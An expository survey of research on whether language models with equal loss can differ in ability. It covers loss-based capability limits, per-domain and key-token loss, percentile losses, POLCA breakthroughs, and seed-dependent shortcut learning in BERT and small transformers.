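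Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross a limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes finished models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised ECI scores but barely changed the loss. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. Companies held back by the limit could also look for better ways to train models.

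A company might also get round a limit by artificially raising its model's loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z zero probability, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains the letter. It could still be highly capable in every other way, so a high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak.

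Ivanov also measured how much ability changes at a fixed loss. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released over 18 months and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each, he calculated the loss of the base model (the model before later training) in a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. A linear formula using only this loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variance in ECI scores. The result barely changed when he measured loss on web pages or a miscellaneous mixture instead of code, which makes the worry about code less serious, at least for these models.

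At a fixed loss, though, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0), or about 10 points over the 18 months. That is about half the pace at which the best open models improved overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure that it would.

The release date stands in for everything that changed over time and that the loss does not reflect. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, and it would produce this result even if base models with equal losses were identical. But newer base models might also have learned something more useful at the same loss, perhaps because of different training data. The formula cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require giving old and new base models the same later training, as Zhang and colleagues did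 with their fine-tuning.

### A strong trend with large differences at one loss

A formula that accounts for 90% of the variance can still leave room for models with the same loss to differ, and how much room depends on the range of models compared. The table lists ten invented models, two at each of five losses, with their scores on a test marked out of 100.

| Loss in nats | Score of one model | Score of the other | Average |
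|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| 2.25 | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| 2.50 | 64 | 56 | 60 |
| 2.75 | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| 3.00 | 44 | 36 | 40 |

The average scores fall on a straight line that drops 40 points per nat. These averages have a variance of 200, and individual models score 4 points above or below the line, which adds a variance of 16. Loss therefore accounts for 200/216, or 93%, of the total variance, and its correlation with score is −0.96. But the two models in each row have the same loss and score 8 points apart, as much as the line drops over 0.2 nats, so loss can't be used to tell which of the two is better.

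Now suppose the ten models have losses between 2.45 and 2.55 nats, with the same line and scatter. The averages run only from 62 to 58, and their variance is 2. Loss now accounts for 2/18 of the variance, or 11%, and the correlation weakens to −0.33. Models with the same loss differ as much as before. The correlation was high in the first group because that group included very good and very bad models.

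Loss varies even less between repeated runs that differ only in their seed. A new seed might change the loss by 0.003 nats, which corresponds to 0.12 points on this line, so almost any difference in score between two such runs would be scatter around the line.

Some of the scatter comes from the choice of test questions rather than from real differences between models. On a test with 400 independent questions, a model that would get 60% right in the long run has a standard error of about 2.4 points from that choice alone. Some models may therefore be closer to the line than their scores suggest.

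The same arithmetic explains an apparent conflict in the evidence from image recognition. Mayilvahanan and colleagues modelled their study on work that found a strong correlation between classifiers' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained showed little sign of this correlation, but they differed only in the random seed and were almost equally accurate on clean photographs. The correlation could be very strong across good and bad classifiers and still predict almost nothing about differences among those 50.

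## Breaking the average into tokens, domains and percentiles

An evaluator has to compute the loss on every token before averaging. An evaluator who keeps these per-token losses can compare two models in much more detail with almost no extra work. The simplest way is to average the losses separately for each kind of text.

### Loss by domain

For *Paloma* (2023), Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues assembled 546 domains of English text and code, such as Wikipedia articles on the visual arts or files in one programming language. They also trained six one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text.

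One of the six models was trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Its perplexity was 14 on one set of academic papers (a loss of 2.6 nats) and 391,171 on another (12.9 nats). The second set contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, and C4's filters had probably removed nearly all such text. A gap of 10.2 nats in one domain changes the average over 546 equally large domains by only 0.019 nats.

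Magnusson and colleagues therefore also averaged the domains' perplexities instead of their losses. The LaTeX-heavy papers belong to a source with seven domains, so a perplexity of 391,171 in one domain pushes the source's average above 55,000, however well the model does on the other six.

Common tokens also account for much of the average loss. In a 7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of vocabulary entries contributed roughly half of the total loss. Common tokens are usually easy to predict, but they appear so often that their small losses add up.

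The six models show how completely a model can fail on one kind of text while doing well on a similar kind. They differed in overall loss, however, so they are not an example of models with the same average but different losses on each kind of text. A domain's loss is also a poor measure of how well a model knows the subject, since the two sets of papers covered overlapping fields and differed mainly in how their compilers had prepared the text.

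### Tokens that depend on distant text

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which perplexity on long documents did not track how well models understood them. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, trace the problem to averaging over all tokens. Most tokens in a long document are predictable from nearby text, so predicting them is a poor test of whether a model can use something it read 50 pages earlier.

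To find the tokens that do depend on distant text, Fang and colleagues use a separate, capable model. It predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from only the previous 4,096 tokens:

difference = ln P(token | full text) − ln P(token | last 4,096 tokens)

A key token has a difference above 2 and a full-text log probability above −2, so the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable and raises its probability above 13.5%. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the whole document. Suppose a contractor's name appears on page 3 of a report and again on page 60. If the name's probability on page 60 is 0.60 with the full text and 0.02 without it, the difference is 3.4 and the name is a key token.

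LongPPL is the perplexity on key tokens alone. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in a set of government reports had a difference above 2. On three long-document benchmarks, the correlation across models between ordinary perplexity and benchmark scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. For LongPPL it ranged from −0.96 to −0.90, where −1 would mean that lower perplexity matched higher scores perfectly. The method worked much less well when Fang and colleagues gave key tokens extra weight instead of excluding the others, and it failed when each model was used to pick its own key tokens.

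Training experiments support the idea that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving extra weight to tokens that benefited from distant text. The model reached 46% accuracy on one retrieval test, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training text was scientific papers, the extra weight raised accuracy only from 14% to 16%.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, come much closer to comparing models at equal loss. They trained a transformer with full attention in every layer and six hybrids in which every other layer uses a more efficient mechanism, such as a window covering only recent tokens. The fitted curves of held-out loss on web pages were nearly the same for all seven designs, but loss on key tokens differed widely early in training and converged later.

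The hybrid with the longest window, 2,048 tokens, was the slowest to improve on key tokens. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a long window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so there is little pressure on the full-attention layers to learn to look further back. The attention heads that retrieve distant information did develop more slowly in that model.

They also removed the signal that encodes token positions from the full-attention layers of a hybrid with a 128-token window. The hybrid's held-out loss barely changed. At 0.22 billion parameters, its score for finding facts planted in long documents rose from 49.6 to 67.8, while its average on 19 short-text benchmarks went from 38.0 to 37.9. This is good evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in one ability. But the difference came from a deliberate design change rather than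 chance, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

A slice chosen for one ability may be useless for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares different styles of short step-by-step reasoning. In that comparison, two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had a correlation of 0.82.

### Following an expert's solution

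*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build a measure for almost any task. A model reads worked solutions to the relevant problems, and the evaluator records how well it predicts each step. Even a model that can't solve a problem may give the crucial step a high probability once it has read the preceding steps.

For each token, Patel and colleagues compute ten statistics, including the loss, the token's rank among the model's predictions and the entropy of the model's probabilities. They average each statistic in eight ways, such as giving rare tokens more weight, which produces 80 scores from one pass over the text.

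Some of these scores contain information that the loss discards. Suppose two models both give the actual next token a probability of 0.5, so each has a loss of 0.69 nats. The first puts the remaining 0.5 on a single wrong token, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. The second spreads it evenly over 50 wrong tokens, so its entropy is 2.65 nats. *HE-SNR* (2026), which concerns software engineering tasks, also uses entropy, but only among a model's leading candidates for the next token.

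Patel and colleagues tested the method on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks, with solutions written by three strong open-weight models. They trained a formula on four benchmarks at a time and used it to rank the models on the other two. The rank correlation between the predicted and true orders averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web pages. The best single statistic chosen in advance averaged 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78.

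The comparison probably understates how much loss can predict. The 18 models had received different kinds of later training, which can change how well a model predicts web pages, and they came from six families that may use different tokenizers. Ivanov's analysis avoided both problems and found a much stronger relationship, though it also used release dates. The formula Patel and colleagues trained also had an advantage, because it had already used results on other benchmarks for 60% of the models it ranked.

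Patel and colleagues also predicted the final accuracy of one model, OLMo-3-7B, from checkpoints covering about the first eighteenth of its training. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points when they used their own scores and 5.9 when they used loss, although loss was more accurate on three of the ten.

### Median and tail

An evaluator can compute percentiles without choosing domains or key tokens, by sorting the losses on all tokens from lowest to highest. The median is the loss in the middle, and 95% of tokens have a loss below the 95th percentile. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which the mean and the median moved in opposite directions.

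In one, they invented 120 facts about fictional things and wrote 30 questions about each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 20 of the questions per fact and tested it on the other ten. The mean loss on the test answers fell to 0.216 after four passes through the data, then rose by 60% to 0.346 after twelve. Accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%, and the median loss kept falling towards zero.

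The rise in the mean came from a minority of answers with very high losses. Many of the highest losses were on fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model gave a question mark a higher probability than the missing name. It could answer differently phrased questions about the same facts. The higher mean therefore overstated how much the model had forgotten, but it also reflected a real fault that someone using that format would notice.

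Over the twelve passes, the failure rate correlated more strongly with the median (0.84) than with the mean (0.27). But the median would have been a bad way to choose a checkpoint, because it was lowest after the twelfth pass, while the model was most accurate after the fourth, when the mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest.

The other experiment used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher was a 34-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The students had the same size and design, but some learned from only the teacher's 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens at each position. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

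| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, Top-40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, Top-15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, Top-5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The Top-5 student had the worst mean loss, the best median loss and the best score. Its training did not reward assigning probability to tokens outside the teacher's top five, so it predicted typical tokens better and surprising ones much worse. Its loss was above 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. Those tokens account for at least 0.29 nats of its mean loss.

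These models were not loss-matched, since their mean losses span 0.27 nats, about a hundred times the typical spread between seeds in a small model. The experiment shows that a training method can make mean loss a poor basis for ranking models, not that two models with equal mean loss can have different abilities.

The judge's scores also call for some caution. The Top-5 student clearly beat the student that learned from all tokens, but its lead over the teacher could be due to chance. All the models sampled each token of their stories from only the 40 most probable, so inaccurate probabilities for unlikely tokens could do little to make a story worse.

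Guo and colleagues compared 18 ordinary models, checkpoints that had trained on the actual next tokens and differed in size, learning rate or length of training. Their mean loss correlated almost perfectly with the judge's score, with a rank correlation of −0.977. Among 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the rank correlation with the judge's score was only −0.186 for mean loss but −0.911 for median loss.

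Disagreement between the mean and the median is a warning sign that is easy to check. They agreed on which of two checkpoints was better for 96% of the ordinary pairs, but for only 51% of the pairs in the distillation group. When they disagree, an evaluator has to decide whether typical or rare tokens matter more. Guo and colleagues still recommend the mean for judging probabilities of rare tokens.

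Percentiles also discard which token had which loss. The invented runs A and B had different losses on "dog" and "tail", but they have the same median (1.84 nats) and the same mean. A token-by-token comparison would distinguish them, and it can also measure how far runs with different seeds diverge.

### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

Average loss usually falls smoothly during training, even if a model learns particular skills suddenly. When hundreds of groups of tokens improve abruptly at different times, their sum looks gradual. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such groups without deciding in advance what they should contain. Their method, POLCA, requires many saved checkpoints and calculations on the weights, so it costs far more than sorting a list of losses. It has four steps:

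1. **Choose directions.** Training moves the weights through a space with millions of dimensions, but earlier work found that most of the movement stays within a small number of directions, the low-rank training subspace. At regular checkpoints, POLCA adds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the ones it already has. It later drops directions along which movement raised the average loss.
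2. **Split each change in loss.** Between two checkpoints, movement along one direction changes a token's loss by about sm + ½cm². Here m is the distance moved, s is the slope of that token's loss in that direction and c is its curvature.
3. **Add up the changes.** The running total gives every token a separate curve for each direction.
4. **Group the tokens.** For each direction, a clustering algorithm finds tokens whose curves have similar shapes and sets aside those that fit no group. A token that needs several skills can belong to different groups in different directions.

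For example, suppose the weights move 0.1 along a direction where a token's loss has a slope of −3, and 0.2 along another where the slope is 1. If we ignore curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and the second raises it by 0.2. The net drop of 0.1 nats hides the larger improvement from the first movement.

Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and count it as hidden if it comes after the ordinary loss has flattened. They first tried the method on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer by position, but it didn't isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. In one of POLCA's groups, 97% did. About 36% of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, while none of the groups based on ordinary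 loss did.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. One group with a sudden change consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated appositives, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar phrases in lists. The curves for appositives and list phrases moved in opposite ways, so the same movement of the weights helped with one construction and hurt with the other.

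The arithmetic result is more convincing than the English one because anyone can check which sums require a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues named the English groups afterwards from parts of speech and typical examples, so those labels are plausible but less certain. The choice of directions also matters. Random directions produced a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of their groups had hidden breakthroughs.

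A sudden fall in loss along one direction also doesn't mean that the model suddenly got better at those tokens, because movement in other directions can offset it. Each experiment followed the training of only one model. Applying POLCA to two runs with equal loss would be more informative, especially if only one of them had a group for carrying.

### What finer cuts miss

An evaluator can compare only the slices that somebody has defined or an algorithm has found. Magnusson and colleagues used domains based on labels that came with the text, such as web addresses and file types, and no such label marks sentences whose meaning depends on a negation. POLCA can find groups without labels, but its automatic naming in English recognises only simple grammatical patterns. Checking more slices also produces more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, comparing two equally good models over 546 domains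 would flag about 27 differences.

Dividing up the evaluation text can't show how a model behaves on inputs the text doesn't contain. In the ResNet experiment, no sorting of the clean photographs could have shown how each network would handle pixelated ones.

Breaking the loss down further also can't distinguish models that make the same predictions through different computations, like the calculator and the multiplication table. Such models have the same loss on every token, so their losses match in every domain and at every percentile. Their entropies and ranks are the same too. POLCA uses the weights as well as the predictions, so it might reveal differences in how two such models learned. But it only shows when groups of tokens improved, so it doesn't explain how the finished model computes its answers.

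## Repeated runs that learn a rule or a shortcut

Experiments on shortcuts usually start by training the same model several times, changing only the seed. The researchers check that the runs have similar scores on held-out data from the training source, then test them on examples where the right rule and the shortcut give different answers. If the training text lacks such examples, the researchers have to write them.

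Wrong answers in such a test can reveal whether a model is guessing or following a shortcut. On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses will be right about half the time, but one that follows a shortcut that always misleads will score close to 0%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) measures shortcut use directly on artificial tasks. During training, a planted signal always agrees with the correct answer, but in the test it no longer does. The shortcut rate is the share of test answers that match the signal. In one task, the signal is whether the answer appears at an even or odd position in the model's written working. The models' wrong answers often followed such signals.

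As with slices of the loss, somebody has to think of a shortcut before a test can detect it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) lists five shortcuts for models that answer questions about a passage, such as assuming that the answer appears near words from the question.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and trained on the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output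 into one of the three answers.

On held-out MNLI examples, every copy had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is lexical overlap, the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. For example, every word of the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor" appears in the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer", so a model using the shortcut would answer "entailment". But the lawyer may never have visited the doctor, so the correct answer is "non-entailment", which in HANS covers both "neutral" and "contradiction". To answer correctly, a model has to consider who visited whom.

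Accuracy on these subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The table gives results for all five kinds of pair in which lexical overlap leads to the wrong answer.

| Kind of pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
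| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS also contains pairs where overlap gives the right answer, and every copy scored at least 93% on those. The copies with better scores were therefore not simply answering "non-entailment" more often. But even 66% is only modestly better than guessing. The copies differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut, and none had fully learned the rule for swaps.

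All 100 copies got nearly all of the passive pairs wrong, so the likely cause is something the copies shared, such as MNLI or the pretrained BERT, rather than chance. Training length also matters. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes through the data, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training for more than ten significantly improves BERT's results on HANS.

Like the ResNet experiment, this one matched runs on accuracy, not loss, and its loss would be computed over three labels rather than the next token. Researchers have since found signs of these differences inside the networks. They found loss barriers between these same BERTs, meaning that loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights. They also found attention patterns that predict which rule a small transformer will follow.

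### Stereotypes as a shortcut

McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERTs would vary even more if the pretraining were different each time. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MNLI. The 100 models had accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, so choosing the best model on MNLI would not have helped find the best one on HANS. The results on HANS also differed systematically between the five pretrained models.

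D'Amour and colleagues also tested for gender stereotypes. The model had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, where one was identified by profession, such as a nurse. The rest of the sentence always contained enough information to decide, but a model could also rely on the fact that most nurses are women. The researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability that the model chose the person identified by profession, then correlated this effect with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

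The 100 models fine-tuned for this task had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on stereotypes (rank correlation 0.08). The shortcut was therefore unnecessary for high accuracy, although the surgical ink may have been necessary for high accuracy on the skin photographs.

A run that does well on one stress test often does no better than other runs on another. Across the language inference tests, most correlations between scores on different tests were weak, and those between HANS and the others ranged from about −0.1 to 0.2. A seed that does well on one test may not even do well on a second test of the same kind. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested image classifiers for certified robustness, which is a proof that sufficiently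 small changes to an image cannot change the model's answer. For handwritten digits, the correlation between results on two test sets was at least 0.966, but for images of frost on Mars it was as low as 0.311. Training many copies and keeping the one with the best stress-test score is therefore an unreliable way to get a robust model.

### Two rules for forming a question

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token, so the training loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The text was artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words. One task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. Two rules could explain the training examples:

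- **The linear rule** moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- **The hierarchical rule** moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which is correct in English.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

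All the training questions were like the first row, where both rules give the same result. The out-of-distribution test used only statements like those in the second row. A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on that test, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The training text also included statements that the model only had to copy, and these determined which rule it was likely to learn. Some contained a center-embedded clause, which interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does in the second row. To predict the verbs in such a sentence, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun. Without any center-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. In both cases, every run scored 100% on ordinary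 test questions.

Mixing the two kinds of statement made the results less predictable. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with simpler ones made runs significantly less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions were steady and similar across seeds, but out-of-distribution accuracy, which Qin and colleagues measured every 2,000 training steps, swung up and down in some runs. In stable runs, that accuracy always ended at 0% or 100%, while less stable runs tended to end in between, applying neither rule consistently.

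The swings are better evidence than the BERT results that loss does not determine which rule a model learns. With the original version of the training data, every run scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test when its training loss levelled off. Accuracy began to rise only later, and many runs had large reversals. A single model could therefore switch between rules with almost no change in loss. But Qin and colleagues did not match the losses exactly, so the switches could still have come with small differences in loss.

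Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the task with 80 seeds per setting and trained for twice as long. When 10% of the copied statements were center-embedded, average out-of-distribution accuracy was about 80%, but the runs formed two clusters, one at 0% and one between 80% and 100%. Someone who trained only one model would probably have seen it succeed and could easily have concluded that this training text reliably teaches the rule.

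An all-or-nothing score can make small differences look like separate clusters. If one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, only the first may get the answer right. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the out-of-distribution questions in one setting. The losses formed separate clusters too, so the scoring method did not cause the split.

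### What decides the outcome

Models can learn different rules only because the training questions are ambiguous. If the questions had included even a modest number like the second row of the table, a model that followed the linear rule would have had a higher loss on them. The rest of the text can only change how likely a model is to learn each rule. Even when all the copied statements were center-embedded, some of the 80 models that Zhao and colleagues trained from different random seeds still learned the linear rule.

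The variety of grammatical structures in the training data also matters. Qin and colleagues changed the number of different structures among the center-embedded statements. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models followed the hierarchical rule only for structures like those they had seen and answered roughly at random on others. With 5 to 20, the runs were unstable. With at least 50, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

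Larger models are more likely to learn a rule, though not always the right one. In one setting Zhao and colleagues tested, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%. A model can also be too small for any seed to succeed. One-layer models learned to count almost perfectly on sequences of the lengths used in training, but all of them failed on sequences twice as long as the longest training sequence.

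In other cases the data matter much more than the seed. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) describes a language model with 11.5 million parameters that was trained on web text and tested on sentence openings such as "Sue cried because". A model that has learned how names relate to pronouns should give "she" a higher probability than "he" as the next word. In one run, the model did so on 94% of test items after 925 steps, but on almost none by step 3,500. The loss curve showed no sign of this change. The training text still contained the relevant examples, but "he" is more common overall, and the model's general tendency to predict it had overridden the rule.

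The rule survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, where girls' names and "she" often occur close together, but in none of the runs on web text. Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories to weaken a different rule, the use of "an" before vowels. Changing half of the instances of "an" to "a" reduced final accuracy from 96% to 67%, and changing all of them reduced it to 0%.

### Runs matched to within 0.005 nats

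In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) matched the loss much more closely than any of the experiments above. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities, each identified only by a number. For 266 of the runs, they took the checkpoint at which held-out loss first came within 0.005 nats of 0.960. They then fine-tuned these checkpoints to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities.

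In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test combined cities from both groups, so a model needed a single internal map of the world to do well. Accuracy on this test ranged from 7.8% to 45.3%, with a median of 15.1%. A model that ignored the question and always gave the most common angle would score about 10%. The runs took between 230,000 and 656,000 steps to reach the same loss, and the faster ones did somewhat better on the test. But the ranking barely changed when Yang and Park used the final checkpoints instead.

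Among the final checkpoints, runs with lower loss tended to be more accurate on the mixed test (correlation −0.41), but the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best performers. Accuracy on unmixed cities did not reliably identify the best runs either, because runs that failed the mixed test could fit the unmixed examples just as well.

A good result depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on either alone. Yang and Park took ten runs and trained a new model for every combination of one run's initial weights with another's data order. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights.

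Yang and Park also showed that the difference lay in the models' internal representations. They trained two poor runs to imitate a good run's internal vectors for each city, and kept this imitation objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the poor runs to imitate the good run's next-token predictions instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%, even though the predictions became more alike. This is strong evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ internally in ways that affect what they can learn next. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because they did not identify a specific rule that the poor runs followed.

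### Evidence from larger models

Large language models probably vary less than this. The question-formation data were deliberately ambiguous, whereas a large collection of ordinary text contains many sentences that fit only the correct rule. Li and Sreedhar tested their pronoun rule on Pythia, a family of public language models. All the models learned the rule early, but the smaller ones then lost it, with the smallest losing the most. Models with at least 410 million parameters kept it.

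Some studies also find that runs with different seeds agree closely. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and 90% of the gaps were no larger than 0.160. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a similar result for a shortcut in Qwen3-1.7B. The model's sensitivity to the prompt template was 23.8 ± 2.4 across three seeds of ordinary fine-tuning.

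However, three seeds can easily miss an uncommon outcome. If one run in ten learns a different rule, three seeds have a 73% chance of missing it. Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that they learned the right rule, since all 100 BERTs agreed on the passive sentences and were almost always wrong.

Other evidence suggests that the variation doesn't disappear in larger models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten Pythia models that differed only in their pretraining seed on facts about invented people and places. The models learned which city each person lived in and which country each city was in, then had to name the country of people whose country they had not been told. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million.

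Zhao and colleagues used still larger models, from the Qwen2.5 family, but randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer. They then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 80 seeds and 10% exam questions, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two clusters, one scoring close to 0% on the exam and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher on the same mixture, but they split in a similar way when exam questions were rarer. The failing runs mainly had not learned to answer in the required format, so the runs differed in ability rather than in whether they learned a rule or a shortcut.

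The lexical overlap shortcut can persist in much larger models than BERT. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored about 92% on MNLI and 98.9% on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer, but only 42.3% on those where it gives the wrong one. A single model can't show whether another seed would have done better. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds of large fine-tuned models because of the cost, so it remains uncertain how much the largest models vary in their use of shortcuts.

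## Repeated pretraining runs and the robustness of safety training

Repeating a whole pretraining run takes far more compute than repeating fine-tuning, so few groups have done it on ordinary text. In their experiments, runs with different seeds have similar average abilities but make different predictions for many individual tokens. The same safety training can also leave them with different weaknesses.

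### How seeds diverge on individual tokens

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared runs that van der Wal and colleagues had trained on The Pile, with five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers calculated the KL divergence between two runs' predictions at each position in 4,662 tokens of held-out text, then averaged it over positions and pairs of runs.

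The divergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities, and the divergence barely changed.
2. From step 16 to 256, the runs quickly became more alike. Each was learning how common every token is, and still ignored the context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, the runs moved sharply apart as they began to use context.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again, at about the time when they started to benefit from longer contexts.

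The loss fell throughout, even in the third phase, so the runs' predictions were getting closer to the true probabilities while getting further from one another. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. Early in training, both runs give each word a probability of 0.1, because they predict from word frequency alone. Their predictions are identical, and both have an excess loss of 1.61 nats. Later, one run gives the words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the other gives them 0.3 and 0.6, and both spread the remaining 0.1 in the same way. The runs still have the same excess loss, now 0.16 nats, but the KL divergence between their predictions has risen from 0 to 0.21 nats.

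In the last phase of training, runs of larger models became more alike faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. This is some reason to expect less variation between runs of today's much larger models. The trend may be stronger than it looks, because the five runs with 410 million parameters included one of the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found.

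The runs' predictions were most similar for common words and function words, such as "the" and "of". For rare words, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, when they were similar only because none of the runs had learned anything yet. Word endings such as "ptions" and "ied" had divergences below 0.04, compared with about 0.41 for tokens in the middle of the ranking and 2.87 for "LEY".

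Overall test scores were much steadier. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors, and the classifiers recovered parts of speech, sentiment and topic about equally well from every seed. However, agreement on individual multiple-choice answers peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and fell to 0.5 by step 10,000. They suspect the early peak came from all the models defaulting to the same wrong answers.

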